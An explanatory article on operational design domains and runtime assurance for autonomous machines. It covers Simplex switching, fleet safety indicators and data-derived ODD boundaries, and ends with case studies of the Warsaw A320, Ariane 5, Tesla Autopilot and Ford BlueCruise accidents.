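The robot can slow down after a single alarm, because an unnecessary slowdown delays it by a few seconds, and wait for confirmation before doing something more disruptive, such as stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce what a vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe.

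**The robot can tighten a limit.** If a stop shows that the floor allows braking of only 0.4 m/s², the robot can recalculate its speed limit from the same equation. This lowers the limit for blind corners from the ODD's 1.0 m/s to about 0.9 m/s. The robot should go slower still, since it is unlikely to have made that one stop on the slipperiest part of the floor.

**The system can restrict its ODD.** A robot whose light sensor has failed can no longer check for 50 lux, but it could continue only in corridors where the building's own system reports the lighting. Brettin and colleagues cite Colwell's example of a car that can detect objects only at a shorter distance after a sensor fails, and so continues only where that distance is enough.

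**The system can hand over to a person.** For example, a member of staff can steer the robot around a broken-down bed. This works only if somebody is available, understands the situation and takes control in time. Until somebody takes control, the robot needs its own response.

The system can **move to a minimal risk condition**. For road vehicles, SAE J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that gets the vehicle there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Not every machine can stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes aeroplanes that fly in a safe circle and spacecraft that move to a safe orbit.

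Stopping can also create a new danger. Brettin and colleagues cite earlier simulations, by several members of the group, of a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street. The group varied the braking and the reaction time of the driver behind, and concluded that this response could be unsafe because it risked a rear-end collision. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire door, or on the route to an operating theatre, also puts people at risk. Its engineers therefore have to choose stopping places in advance and make sure that the robot can reach one even if a sensor fails.

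### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally controls the machine, but a simpler backup can take over if the complex one makes a dangerous decision. The complex controller may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, but engineers do verify the backup and the decision module that chooses between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not need to do everything the complex controller does. The delivery robot's backup, for example, may only need to brake.

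The decision module has to switch to the backup before an accident becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time. The machine must always stay in recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can still keep it safe.

Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a closed door at 1.0 m/s. By the equation used for the blind corner, it needs 1.3 m to stop when braking at 0.5 m/s², so its state is recoverable only if the door is at least that far away. But the decision module checks only ten times a second, and the robot can travel 0.1 m between checks. The module therefore has to switch at the first check where the distance is less than 1.4 m. If it let the robot continue at 1.35 m, the robot would be 1.25 m from the door at the next check and could not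 stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a general form of this rule, which shrinks the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one time step.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to a pavement delivery robot that has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The robot's complex controller learned by imitating examples, and its two backup controllers are versions of a simple path-following rule.

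Before the robot was used, the group calculated reachable sets to find the positions and headings from which each backup could bring it back to the path without breaking the 1 m limit. They did this separately for different path curvatures, because a robot can recover from a larger error on some bends than on others. While the robot is running, the decision module predicts the result of the complex controller's next command and allows the command if at least one backup could still recover the robot afterwards. It returns control to the complex controller only when the robot is well inside a region where the backup is stable, which prevents rapid switching between controllers.

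Predicting one step ahead was enough for safety in a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation. To find how far ahead the module needed to predict in practice, the group used a more realistic simulator that included effects the equations left out. Tests on the real robot gave a similar result. The group reports that the robot stayed within its limit when they introduced faults, and that each decision took at most 4.13 ms. However, the proof covers only the path curvatures chosen in advance and assumes that the wheels do not slide sideways. On an icy pavement, the decision module could allow a command from which neither backup could recover.

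*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees the machine will remain safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a failed brake. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues remove the need to verify the backup in advance by checking safety during operation. Engineers can then use a neural network as the backup, but the checks have to finish in time.

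The same idea works when a person is in control. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system on board could respond without identifying why the pilot had stopped responding. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

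### What if the connection to a remote driver fails?

Some operators use a remote driver when an automated car reaches something outside its ODD, such as a construction site. Brettin and colleagues consider a connection failure during remote driving. The automated system would then have to stop the car safely in a place where the system was not designed to work.

Allowing remote driving only where measurements show a good connection cannot guarantee that the connection will hold, because it depends on masts and network traffic that the car's manufacturer does not control. Brettin and colleagues propose a separate ODD for remote driving, limited to conditions in which the car can reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. They suggest a dedicated on-board system for this. It would have to recognise workers, barriers and traffic well enough to choose a safe place to stop, but it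 would not have to drive through the construction site.

This makes a lost connection an interruption instead of an immediate danger, and replaces an unanswerable question about the network with one that engineers can test on the car. It also means remote driving cannot extend the car's ODD to every place where a human could drive. The places that are hardest for the automated system may also be hard for the stopping system, so remote driving could add only a small area. Brettin and colleagues develop the proposal through an example and do not measure how often such a system would stop safely.

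The car would still need to detect the boundary of its remote-driving ODD, because a remote driver could cross it without noticing. The hospital could apply the same rule to its robot, letting staff steer it remotely past an obstacle only where the robot could find a safe stopping place by itself if the wireless network failed.

### Comparing a fleet with its safety case

A robot cannot detect some errors on its own. A single long stop may be bad luck, but a pattern of long stops across a fleet suggests that the model is wrong. The operator can find such patterns by comparing the event rates predicted in the safety case with those measured in use.

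Suppose a group of hospitals has 20 robots, which together make 1,000 hard stops a week. The safety case predicts from the braking tests that at most 1 per cent of stops, or about ten a week, will be worse than the model allows. If the true rate is 1 per cent, 14 or more bad stops will occur by chance in about one week in seven, so 14 is no reason to change anything. But 25 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks, so the operator should look for a cause if that happens.

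The right response depends on that cause. If most of the bad stops follow floor polishing, the hospitals can narrow the ODD by keeping robots off newly polished floors until someone has measured the grip. If they occur on every floor but only with older robots, the tyres may be worn, and the operator can replace them. Until the operator knows the cause, it can lower the speed limit everywhere.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this comparison. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. A value beyond the threshold means the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) show in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* how this could work for automated trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snow.

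They argue that a truck is safe when it leaves its ODD because it measures the conditions correctly, detects that it has left the ODD, and then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Their general template contained only the first two steps, and they added the manoeuvre when they applied the template to the truck. They use this omission to show that a template can be wrong and need revision. Possible indicators include how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow and how often a minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition.

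If too many trucks fail to detect heavy snow, the developers look for the cause and may restrict the ODD or change the sensors. If too many manoeuvres fail, they may have to improve the manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues also let developers adjust the threshold, especially early in commercial use, when the original assumptions may have been poor. Adjusting it is reasonable if there is new evidence about the risk, but a developer could raise the threshold repeatedly until the warnings stop.

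The rate of missed snow is also hard to measure, because a truck does not log snow it fails to detect. The operator needs an independent source, such as weather stations or later review of the camera images. The hospitals would likewise have to compare their robots' logs with the cleaners' records to learn how often a robot crossed a wet floor without a warning.

Indicators like these are useful mainly because they track events that happen much more often than injuries. If the 20 robots each run for eight hours a day, they complete 58,400 hours a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that injuries occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the operator would need about 300,000 hours without an injury, which would take just over five years. Bad stops would reveal a problem with the floor within weeks.

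## Can operating conditions be derived from data?

Engineers can use records such as a fleet's logs to write the ODD, as well as to show that a safety case is wrong. Experts usually write the ODD before the system is in use, from their own knowledge and a standard taxonomy. They can often give a sensible range for each attribute, but find it much harder to say how the attributes limit one another.

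### Why experts struggle with relations

The delivery robot's ODD has eight attributes and only one relation, between light and speed. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, any of which might need a rule. Thirty attributes form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues describe such relations as almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather. One of their examples is an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on both weather and visibility.

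Components that learn from data make the problem worse. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions, but defining an ODD requires them to do so.

An early attempt to start from data came from aviation. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, proposed a way to describe each parameter of an ODD and sorted the data a system can encounter in use into categories. Christensen and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, go further and calculate the ODD's boundary from recorded states. If a robot has never driven fast in dim light, that combination falls outside the boundary without anyone writing a rule to exclude it.

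### From recorded states to a score

Each recorded state is a point whose coordinates are its attributes, such as 90 lux and 0.4 m/s. The program rescales the attributes so that their units do not affect the result, and keeps each distinct point as an "anchor". It then gives each anchor a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernel's value is 0.61 at one kernel width from the anchor, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three.

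The kernel width depends on the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. Where anchors are close together, the kernels are wide enough to fill the gaps. An isolated anchor gets a narrower kernel, so one odd record has little influence.

The program combines the scores α₁ to α_N from all N anchors into a single membership score for a new state x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

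If there are two anchors and they give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

This score is not the probability that the state is safe. Many weak scores can combine into a high one. For example, 100 anchors that each give 0.05 produce a score of 0.994, although none is close to the state. Repeated records would also inflate the score. A robot waiting for a lift might record the same state hundreds of times, so the program merges records that are identical within the resolution of the sensors.

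Engineers may also have records of states they know are outside the ODD. The program finds the outside point with the highest score, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score, and repeats until every outside point scores below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

Finally, the engineers choose the lowest score at which a state counts as inside. They hold back some of the inside records and use conformal calibration, the method that set the margins around pedestrians. With 99 held-back records and an allowed error of 10 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A future state of the same kind then has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded. The calibration does not limit how many outside states the program wrongly accepts.

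The method produces the same boundary from the same records, whatever their order, so an assessor can rebuild the boundary and check it. Accuracy is not the main reason to choose this method, because on each of five artificial test shapes, at least one standard statistical method separated inside from outside slightly better.

Christensen and colleagues also propose a less useful test for whether two ODDs are similar. Two ODDs pass if the system can produce the same set of outputs in both, apart from negligible differences. A collision-avoidance system that gives nine pieces of advice could produce all nine in a very narrow ODD and in a very broad one, and the two would count as similar. The group acknowledges that the definition ignores how often each output occurs and how much it matters for safety.

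### A test on collision-avoidance data

The group tested the method on two simplified systems that help aircraft avoid each other. One advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other to turn left or right. Their recorded states include the position of the other aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Earlier research had set a permitted range for each attribute, so the group could compare its results with a known ODD.

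For each system, the group generated a million test states. Half came from the permitted ranges, widened by 10 per cent, and half came from making small random changes to the anchors. Precision is the share of accepted states that are inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of states inside the known ODD that the method accepts.

| System | Anchors | Test states inside the known ODD | Precision | Recall at the calibrated threshold |
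|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 622,110 | 78.9% | Above 0.99 | 0.592 |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | 73.8% | Above 0.99 | 0.461 |

The low recall would make the systems much less available. The data-derived boundary excludes about 41 per cent of the permitted test states for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. The test states do not reflect how often aircraft meet each situation, so these percentages are not shares of flying time. For states like the recorded ones, the threshold allows the boundary to exclude 10 per cent. Even that is a lot, since a hospital robot that stopped at one state in ten would rarely finish a delivery.

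Lowering the threshold almost to zero raises recall only to 0.633 and 0.655, because large parts of the known ODD contain no records. To include those parts, engineers would need more data or an expert's judgement that the system can work there.

Part of the loss may also come from how the method handles angles. Directions of 179° and −179° are 2° apart, but the horizontal system's kernels treat them as 358° apart. Records on one side of the ±180° boundary therefore give no support to states just across it.

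The high precision is weaker evidence than it appears, because the known ODDs in this test are plain ranges with no relations between attributes. Accepting every value between the lowest and highest recorded for each attribute might have been just as precise, with better recall if the records reach the ends of the ranges. The test shows that the method rarely accepts states beyond the permitted ranges, but it does not show that the method can find relations that experts miss.

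### Holes in the recorded conditions

A better test of relations is whether the method excludes dangerous combinations of values that are each acceptable separately. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, often fails this test because it includes every point on a straight line between two records. Suppose the other aircraft is 1,000 feet above in one record and 1,000 feet below in another, and in both the aircraft are five seconds from their closest approach. The hull then includes the dangerous state halfway between these records, in which both aircraft are at the same height.

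Christensen and colleagues excluded such a region from the vertical system's data. It covered states with a height difference of at most 300 feet and at most eight seconds to go. They chose 20,000 anchors from the remaining records and measured how often each method wrongly accepted held-back states from the excluded region. The rate was 0.547 for the convex hull and 0.042 for the kernel method. When they also gave the kernel method outside points from the region, its rate fell to 0.0055.

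The first improvement is useful in practice because it needs no examples of danger. The second relied on 62,192 outside points, more than three for every anchor, and a hospital is unlikely to have that many records of conditions it wants to avoid. The test states also came from the same region as the outside points, and shrinking the kernels near one known hazard does not protect against a hazard elsewhere.

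Artificial shapes with known boundaries gave similar results. The group measured overlap as the area shared by the calculated and true regions, divided by the total area the two covered. For a banana-shaped region, the overlap was 0.775 with kernels and 0.338 with the hull. For two separate discs, it was 0.855 and 0.488, respectively.

The method is harder to use with more attributes. In a test with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86.4 per cent of the states outside the true region. Calibrated thresholds wrongly accepted between 0.2 and 6.4 per cent of outside states across tests on three shapes, including the one with five attributes.

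Data also become sparse quickly. If the engineers divided each of the delivery robot's eight attributes into ten bands, there would be 100 million combinations. A robot that recorded a new one every second for eight hours a day would need more than nine years to record them all. Many combinations never occur in a real hospital, but the engineers cannot tell from the records alone which of the missing ones are impossible and which are just rare.

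### Adding probabilities to the boundary

The kernel method merges repeated records, so its boundary does not show how often each condition occurs. Testers need these frequencies to predict a failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore proposes an ODD that gives each combination of conditions a probability.

To illustrate the problem, Wiesbrock describes a program that correctly identifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another, with 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have found this by weighting the results for cats and dogs to match the real proportions.

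Two hospitals could likewise use the same ODD and have very different risks. Suppose the delivery robot misses one person in 10,000 in good light and one in 500 in dim light. If 5 per cent of encounters happen in dim light, it will miss about two people in 10,000 encounters. If 40 per cent do, it will miss about nine. Knowing how likely each condition is therefore helps a hospital estimate how often something will go wrong where the ODD allows the robot to go.

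To build the model, engineers divide each attribute into classes and estimate how common each class is, using sources such as weather statistics. They then describe how the attributes depend on one another, and a program calculates the probability of each combination. Suppose it snows 5 per cent of the time and is warm half the time. If the two were independent, it would be both snowing and warm 2.5 per cent of the time. When an engineer adds the rule that it never snows in warm weather, the program assigns all the snow to cold weather, so it snows in 10 per cent of the cold hours. The overall shares of snow and warm weather stay the same.

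Engineers can also describe looser relations, such as that high-speed railway lines tend to have gentler curves. This saves them from filling in a table for every combination, but most of the numbers still come from published statistics and expert judgement rather than the system's own logs. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach with a railway model that generates random tracks, signals, road crossings, weather and cars. The model leaves out relations between moving objects, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough probabilities gave better results than covering combinations evenly, but the new technique has not yet been tested in detail.

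The probabilities also help testers decide how many tests to run. Suppose a robot may fail in at most 1 per cent of encounters and its developers expect a true rate of 0.5 per cent. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of each kind of wrong verdict, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 3,130 randomly chosen tests. A run of 299 tests without a failure would also support the 1 per cent limit, but a robot with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would complete such a run only about 22 per cent of the time. For a limit of one failure in a million, the formula requires about 31.5 million tests, which would be practical only in simulation.

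Tests that sample conditions at their real frequencies will include few rare ones. A condition that occurs in one encounter in 10,000 has only about a 27 per cent chance of appearing in 3,130 tests, so testers have to examine rare but dangerous conditions separately. They can reweight old results to match a new hospital, but reweighting cannot show how the robot performs in dim light if nobody tested it in dim light.

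An average can also hide a serious failure. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin but still roughly meets its overall target. The remedy is to set a limit for each group and choose enough tests to check each limit.

### Recorded conditions and safe conditions

The main objection to deriving an ODD from data, which Christensen and colleagues accept, is that data show where a system has operated, not where it is safe. The resulting ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the records and excludes safe conditions that are missing from them. About a tenth of the vertical system's records were in the region that the group later excluded, and in the main test the method used those records as anchors like any others.

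Suppose the delivery robots have crossed wet floors 400 times without hitting anyone. This shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that collisions happen in less than about 0.75 per cent of such crossings, if future crossings are similar. If nobody stepped out in front of the robots, the crossings did not test their emergency braking. Yet the kernel method would treat those wet floors as part of the ODD.

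In practice the robots' records would not show which floors were wet, because the robots cannot sense water or grip. Crossings on wet and dry floors at the same speed and in the same light would be the same data point, and no method can draw a boundary using an attribute that nobody recorded.

The reasons why records cover some conditions and not others also matter. Records of skilled pilots landing in fog are poor evidence that a neural network can do the same. If a hospital switched its robots off during visiting hours because of noise complaints, the gap in the data would have nothing to do with safety.

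A program can make errors even on familiar data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a trained program often gets some of its training examples wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects, not by the unfamiliar inputs it finds.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features a landing system relies on are present in the network's internal representation of an image. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This check concerns what the network can handle, which cannot be determined from the range of recorded weather and positions.

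**Expert exclusions** deal only with hazards that people already know about. The hospital could require a state to have a dry floor and a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, as well as a score above the threshold. This rule covers every slippery floor, including those with no records, whereas an outside point affects only the kernels near it.

Outcome labels add information about what happened in each recorded state. *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, a patent document on Justia, derives the ODD from the part of a proposed set of conditions in which a driving system's evaluated risk stays within a limit. Engineers evaluate the system on a map under different environmental conditions and can update the ODD as new data arrive. To assess the ODD of cars with lane-keeping systems, Farah, Bhusari and colleagues developed a method that combines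 a calculated measure of driving risk with one based on drivers' behaviour and trust.

The braking the delivery robot achieved in each hard stop would be a useful label, since hard stops are much more common than collisions. The engineers could exclude places and times where braking falls below the 0.5 m/s² that the ODD's top speed requires.

This needs much more data than listing the visited states does. If the engineers divided the ODD into 50 regions and wanted 299 good stops in each, enough to support a limit of 1 per cent, they would need 14,950 stops. Like the brake model, the labels could go out of date after a change of software or tyres.

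The engineers also have to test the new boundary on fresh data. If they exclude every region where a stop was too weak, the remaining regions will have a perfect record, even if some of them have it only by chance.

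## What has happened when the stated conditions were wrong?

A system may have a perfect record only because it has not yet met the conditions its designers got wrong. In the accidents below, official investigators found that the machines largely did what their designers had specified. The designers had described an operating condition wrongly, left one out, or relied on someone else to check it.

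### Warsaw, 1993: the A320's test for being on the ground

An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Using either in the air would be dangerous, so the Airbus A320's software released them only when it detected that the aircraft had landed. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the spoilers required either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear strut or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The reversers required the load on both struts. The crew could not override either rule.

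On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier crews had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed. The last wind report from the control tower implied a slight headwind. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above the landing limit of 10 knots. Heavy rain had also left water on the runway.

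The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The left strut did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes, but at that speed the wings were still carrying much of that weight. Wheel speed did not release the spoilers earlier either, probably because the tyres were aquaplaning from the start and the wheels did not spin up.

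The pilot tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they did not begin to work until about four seconds after the left strut registered the landing. The report is inconsistent about the reason. Its account of the flight links the brakes to the 72-knot threshold, but its description of the braking system gives a different threshold.

The aircraft covered about 755 m during the nine-second delay. It left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond the end, and one of the pilots and a passenger died. A rough calculation suggests that without the delay it would have stopped about 200 m before the end of the runway. It first touched the runway at 170 knots and, at the average deceleration it later achieved, would have needed about 1,820 m to stop. This assumes that the brakes would have worked as well at the higher speed, which is doubtful on a wet surface.

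The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. Their instruments showed the tailwind, and they could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away. The Commission added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and that the manual gave too little information about how much runway a faster landing needs. The manual had corrections for smaller effects, such as ice on the aircraft, but none for the extra 20 knots.

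The report recommended adding that correction. It also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, and that the Polish authorities improve the weather information given to pilots.

An override would have helped only a crew who realised what was wrong. The underlying problem was that the software could not directly detect that the aircraft was on the ground. It inferred this from strut load and wheel speed, which work well in a firm landing on a surface that grips. Both are less reliable in a fast, light landing on a wet runway, when early braking matters most.

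### Ariane 5, 1996: a number too large for its space

The European rocket Ariane 5 used almost the same inertial reference system as its predecessor, Ariane 4. This system measures the rocket's movements and sends data on its orientation to the main computer. The software relied on a value related to horizontal velocity, called the horizontal bias, staying small enough to fit into a 16-bit signed integer, which holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

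An assumption that was true of Ariane 4 did not hold for Ariane 5, which took a different path after lift-off and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference system. The supplier therefore had no stated condition to check the software against.

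The first Ariane 5 took off on 4 June 1996 and flew normally for about 30 seconds. The following chain of events then destroyed it within about three seconds.

1. The software calculated the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values, and tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer. The value was too large, so the conversion caused an error.
2. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit did so first, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine.
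3. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply, broke up under the force of the air, and destroyed itself.

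The backup could not help because it had the same hardware and software and was measuring the same flight. Duplicate units protect against random faults. If two units each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million. But if the cause is a value the software cannot handle, both units fail together, and the chance of losing both stays at one in 1,000. The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

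The calculation was also no longer needed when it failed. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

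Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and believed that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief, and no justification for the decision in the source code.

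A test could have revealed the error. The project had planned to include the real inertial units in its full-flight simulations, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. The Board accepted the technical reasons, such as the limited precision of artificial test signals, but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

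The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors in the specification and design of the inertial unit's software. It recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, including the trajectory in the specification and tests, and having sensors continue to send their best available data after an error. It also asked the project to find every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and said every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limitations. Such a declaration for the inertial unit would have been a short ODD, and anyone comparing it with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have seen the conflict.

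### Williston, 2016: a condition that only the manual stated

Partial automation, or SAE level 2, controls a car's steering and speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In its owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot, its level 2 system, only on limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. This condition mattered because Autopilot could not reliably detect traffic crossing the car's path.

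In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The highway had ordinary junctions, and the oncoming lorry had turned left across the Tesla's path. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the emergency braking did not operate. The agency calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other vehicle and react.

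Before making Autopilot available, the car checked the driver's seat belt, the speed and whether there was a vehicle ahead, but not the type of road. It also checked for the driver's hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. During 37 minutes of automated driving on that trip, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB called steering force a "poor surrogate" for attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

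Two federal agencies examined the same system and reached different conclusions because they asked different questions. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested the emergency braking and found no defect. The system avoided most rear-end crashes, and no company that NHTSA contacted had designed its braking for crossing traffic. The NTSB considered where drivers could use the system. It found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver stay inattentive for long periods and use the system against the manufacturer's guidance.

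The NTSB recommended that makers of partial automation build in safeguards that limit its use to the conditions they designed it for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify those safeguards. Such limits were technically possible, because by the time of the report Autopilot could identify the type of road from satellite positioning, commercial road data and speed signs.

After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before its hands-off warning and made the timing depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The problem came up again in an NTSB report on a later fatal Tesla crash, which lists the assessment of ODD-related risks among its safety issues.

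### Ford BlueCruise, 2024: an enforced road type and a missing relation

Ford enforced the condition that Tesla had only stated in its manual, at least for hands-free driving. Its BlueCruise system allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel only on mapped, limited-access highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, and only up to 80 mph. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, is not restricted by road type and works up to 113 mph.

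Two fatal crashes in early 2024 happened at night with the hands-free mode engaged, on motorway-type roads where its use was permitted. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane, killing that car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph and killed both drivers. In each case, the vehicle in front of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle, but the Ford did not brake.

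The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how several protections failed to cover this situation. Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control was designed not to slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking, since a sensor can mistake a distant bridge or sign for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this restriction. The separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to respond in conditions like those of the two crashes. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and continue to use BlueCruise.

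Ford's conditions therefore did not relate the car's speed to its ability to respond to stationary traffic. The hands-free mode could handle 75 mph on a clear road, and its cruise control could respond to a stopped car when travelling at 60 mph, but nobody could rely on it to do so at 75. An ODD could not reasonably exclude stopped vehicles, since drivers cannot predict them before entering a motorway. Ford could have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph, but the system would still have had to recognise the stopped car as a hazard through its sensors.

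That left the driver, whom the car monitored with a camera. The system warned drivers who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. It classified the driver in the San Antonio crash as attentive, although in the last five seconds before the crash he spent four seconds looking at the car's central screen and looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

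For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, which rates cars' safety in Europe, requires systems to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to this rule would probably have warned him about the repeated glances. That might not have prevented the crash, because he had already received two warnings in those 30 seconds, the second eight seconds before the impact.

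In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators suspected that she was looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. They asked another driver, seated in the same position in a similar car, to look at a phone there, and the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Tracking a driver's eyes is better than measuring force at the wheel, but gaze direction is still only a proxy for attention to the road.

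The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone, where the speed limit was 45 mph. BlueCruise did not treat work zones as a separate condition, although it usually switched off where lanes were closed or narrowed. An optional function could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The car was travelling at 72.4 mph, which gave it about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that if the car had been travelling at 45 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

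On 31 March 2026, the NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. It cited distraction and overreliance on automation in both, and alcohol in the Philadelphia crash. For the San Antonio crash, it listed a contributing factor: the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car. For the Philadelphia crash, it criticised Ford for failing to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise.

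The agency recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding more strictly, and improve driver monitoring. These recommendations apply to new vehicles, not to cars Ford has already sold. The agency also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation based on what the whole system can do.

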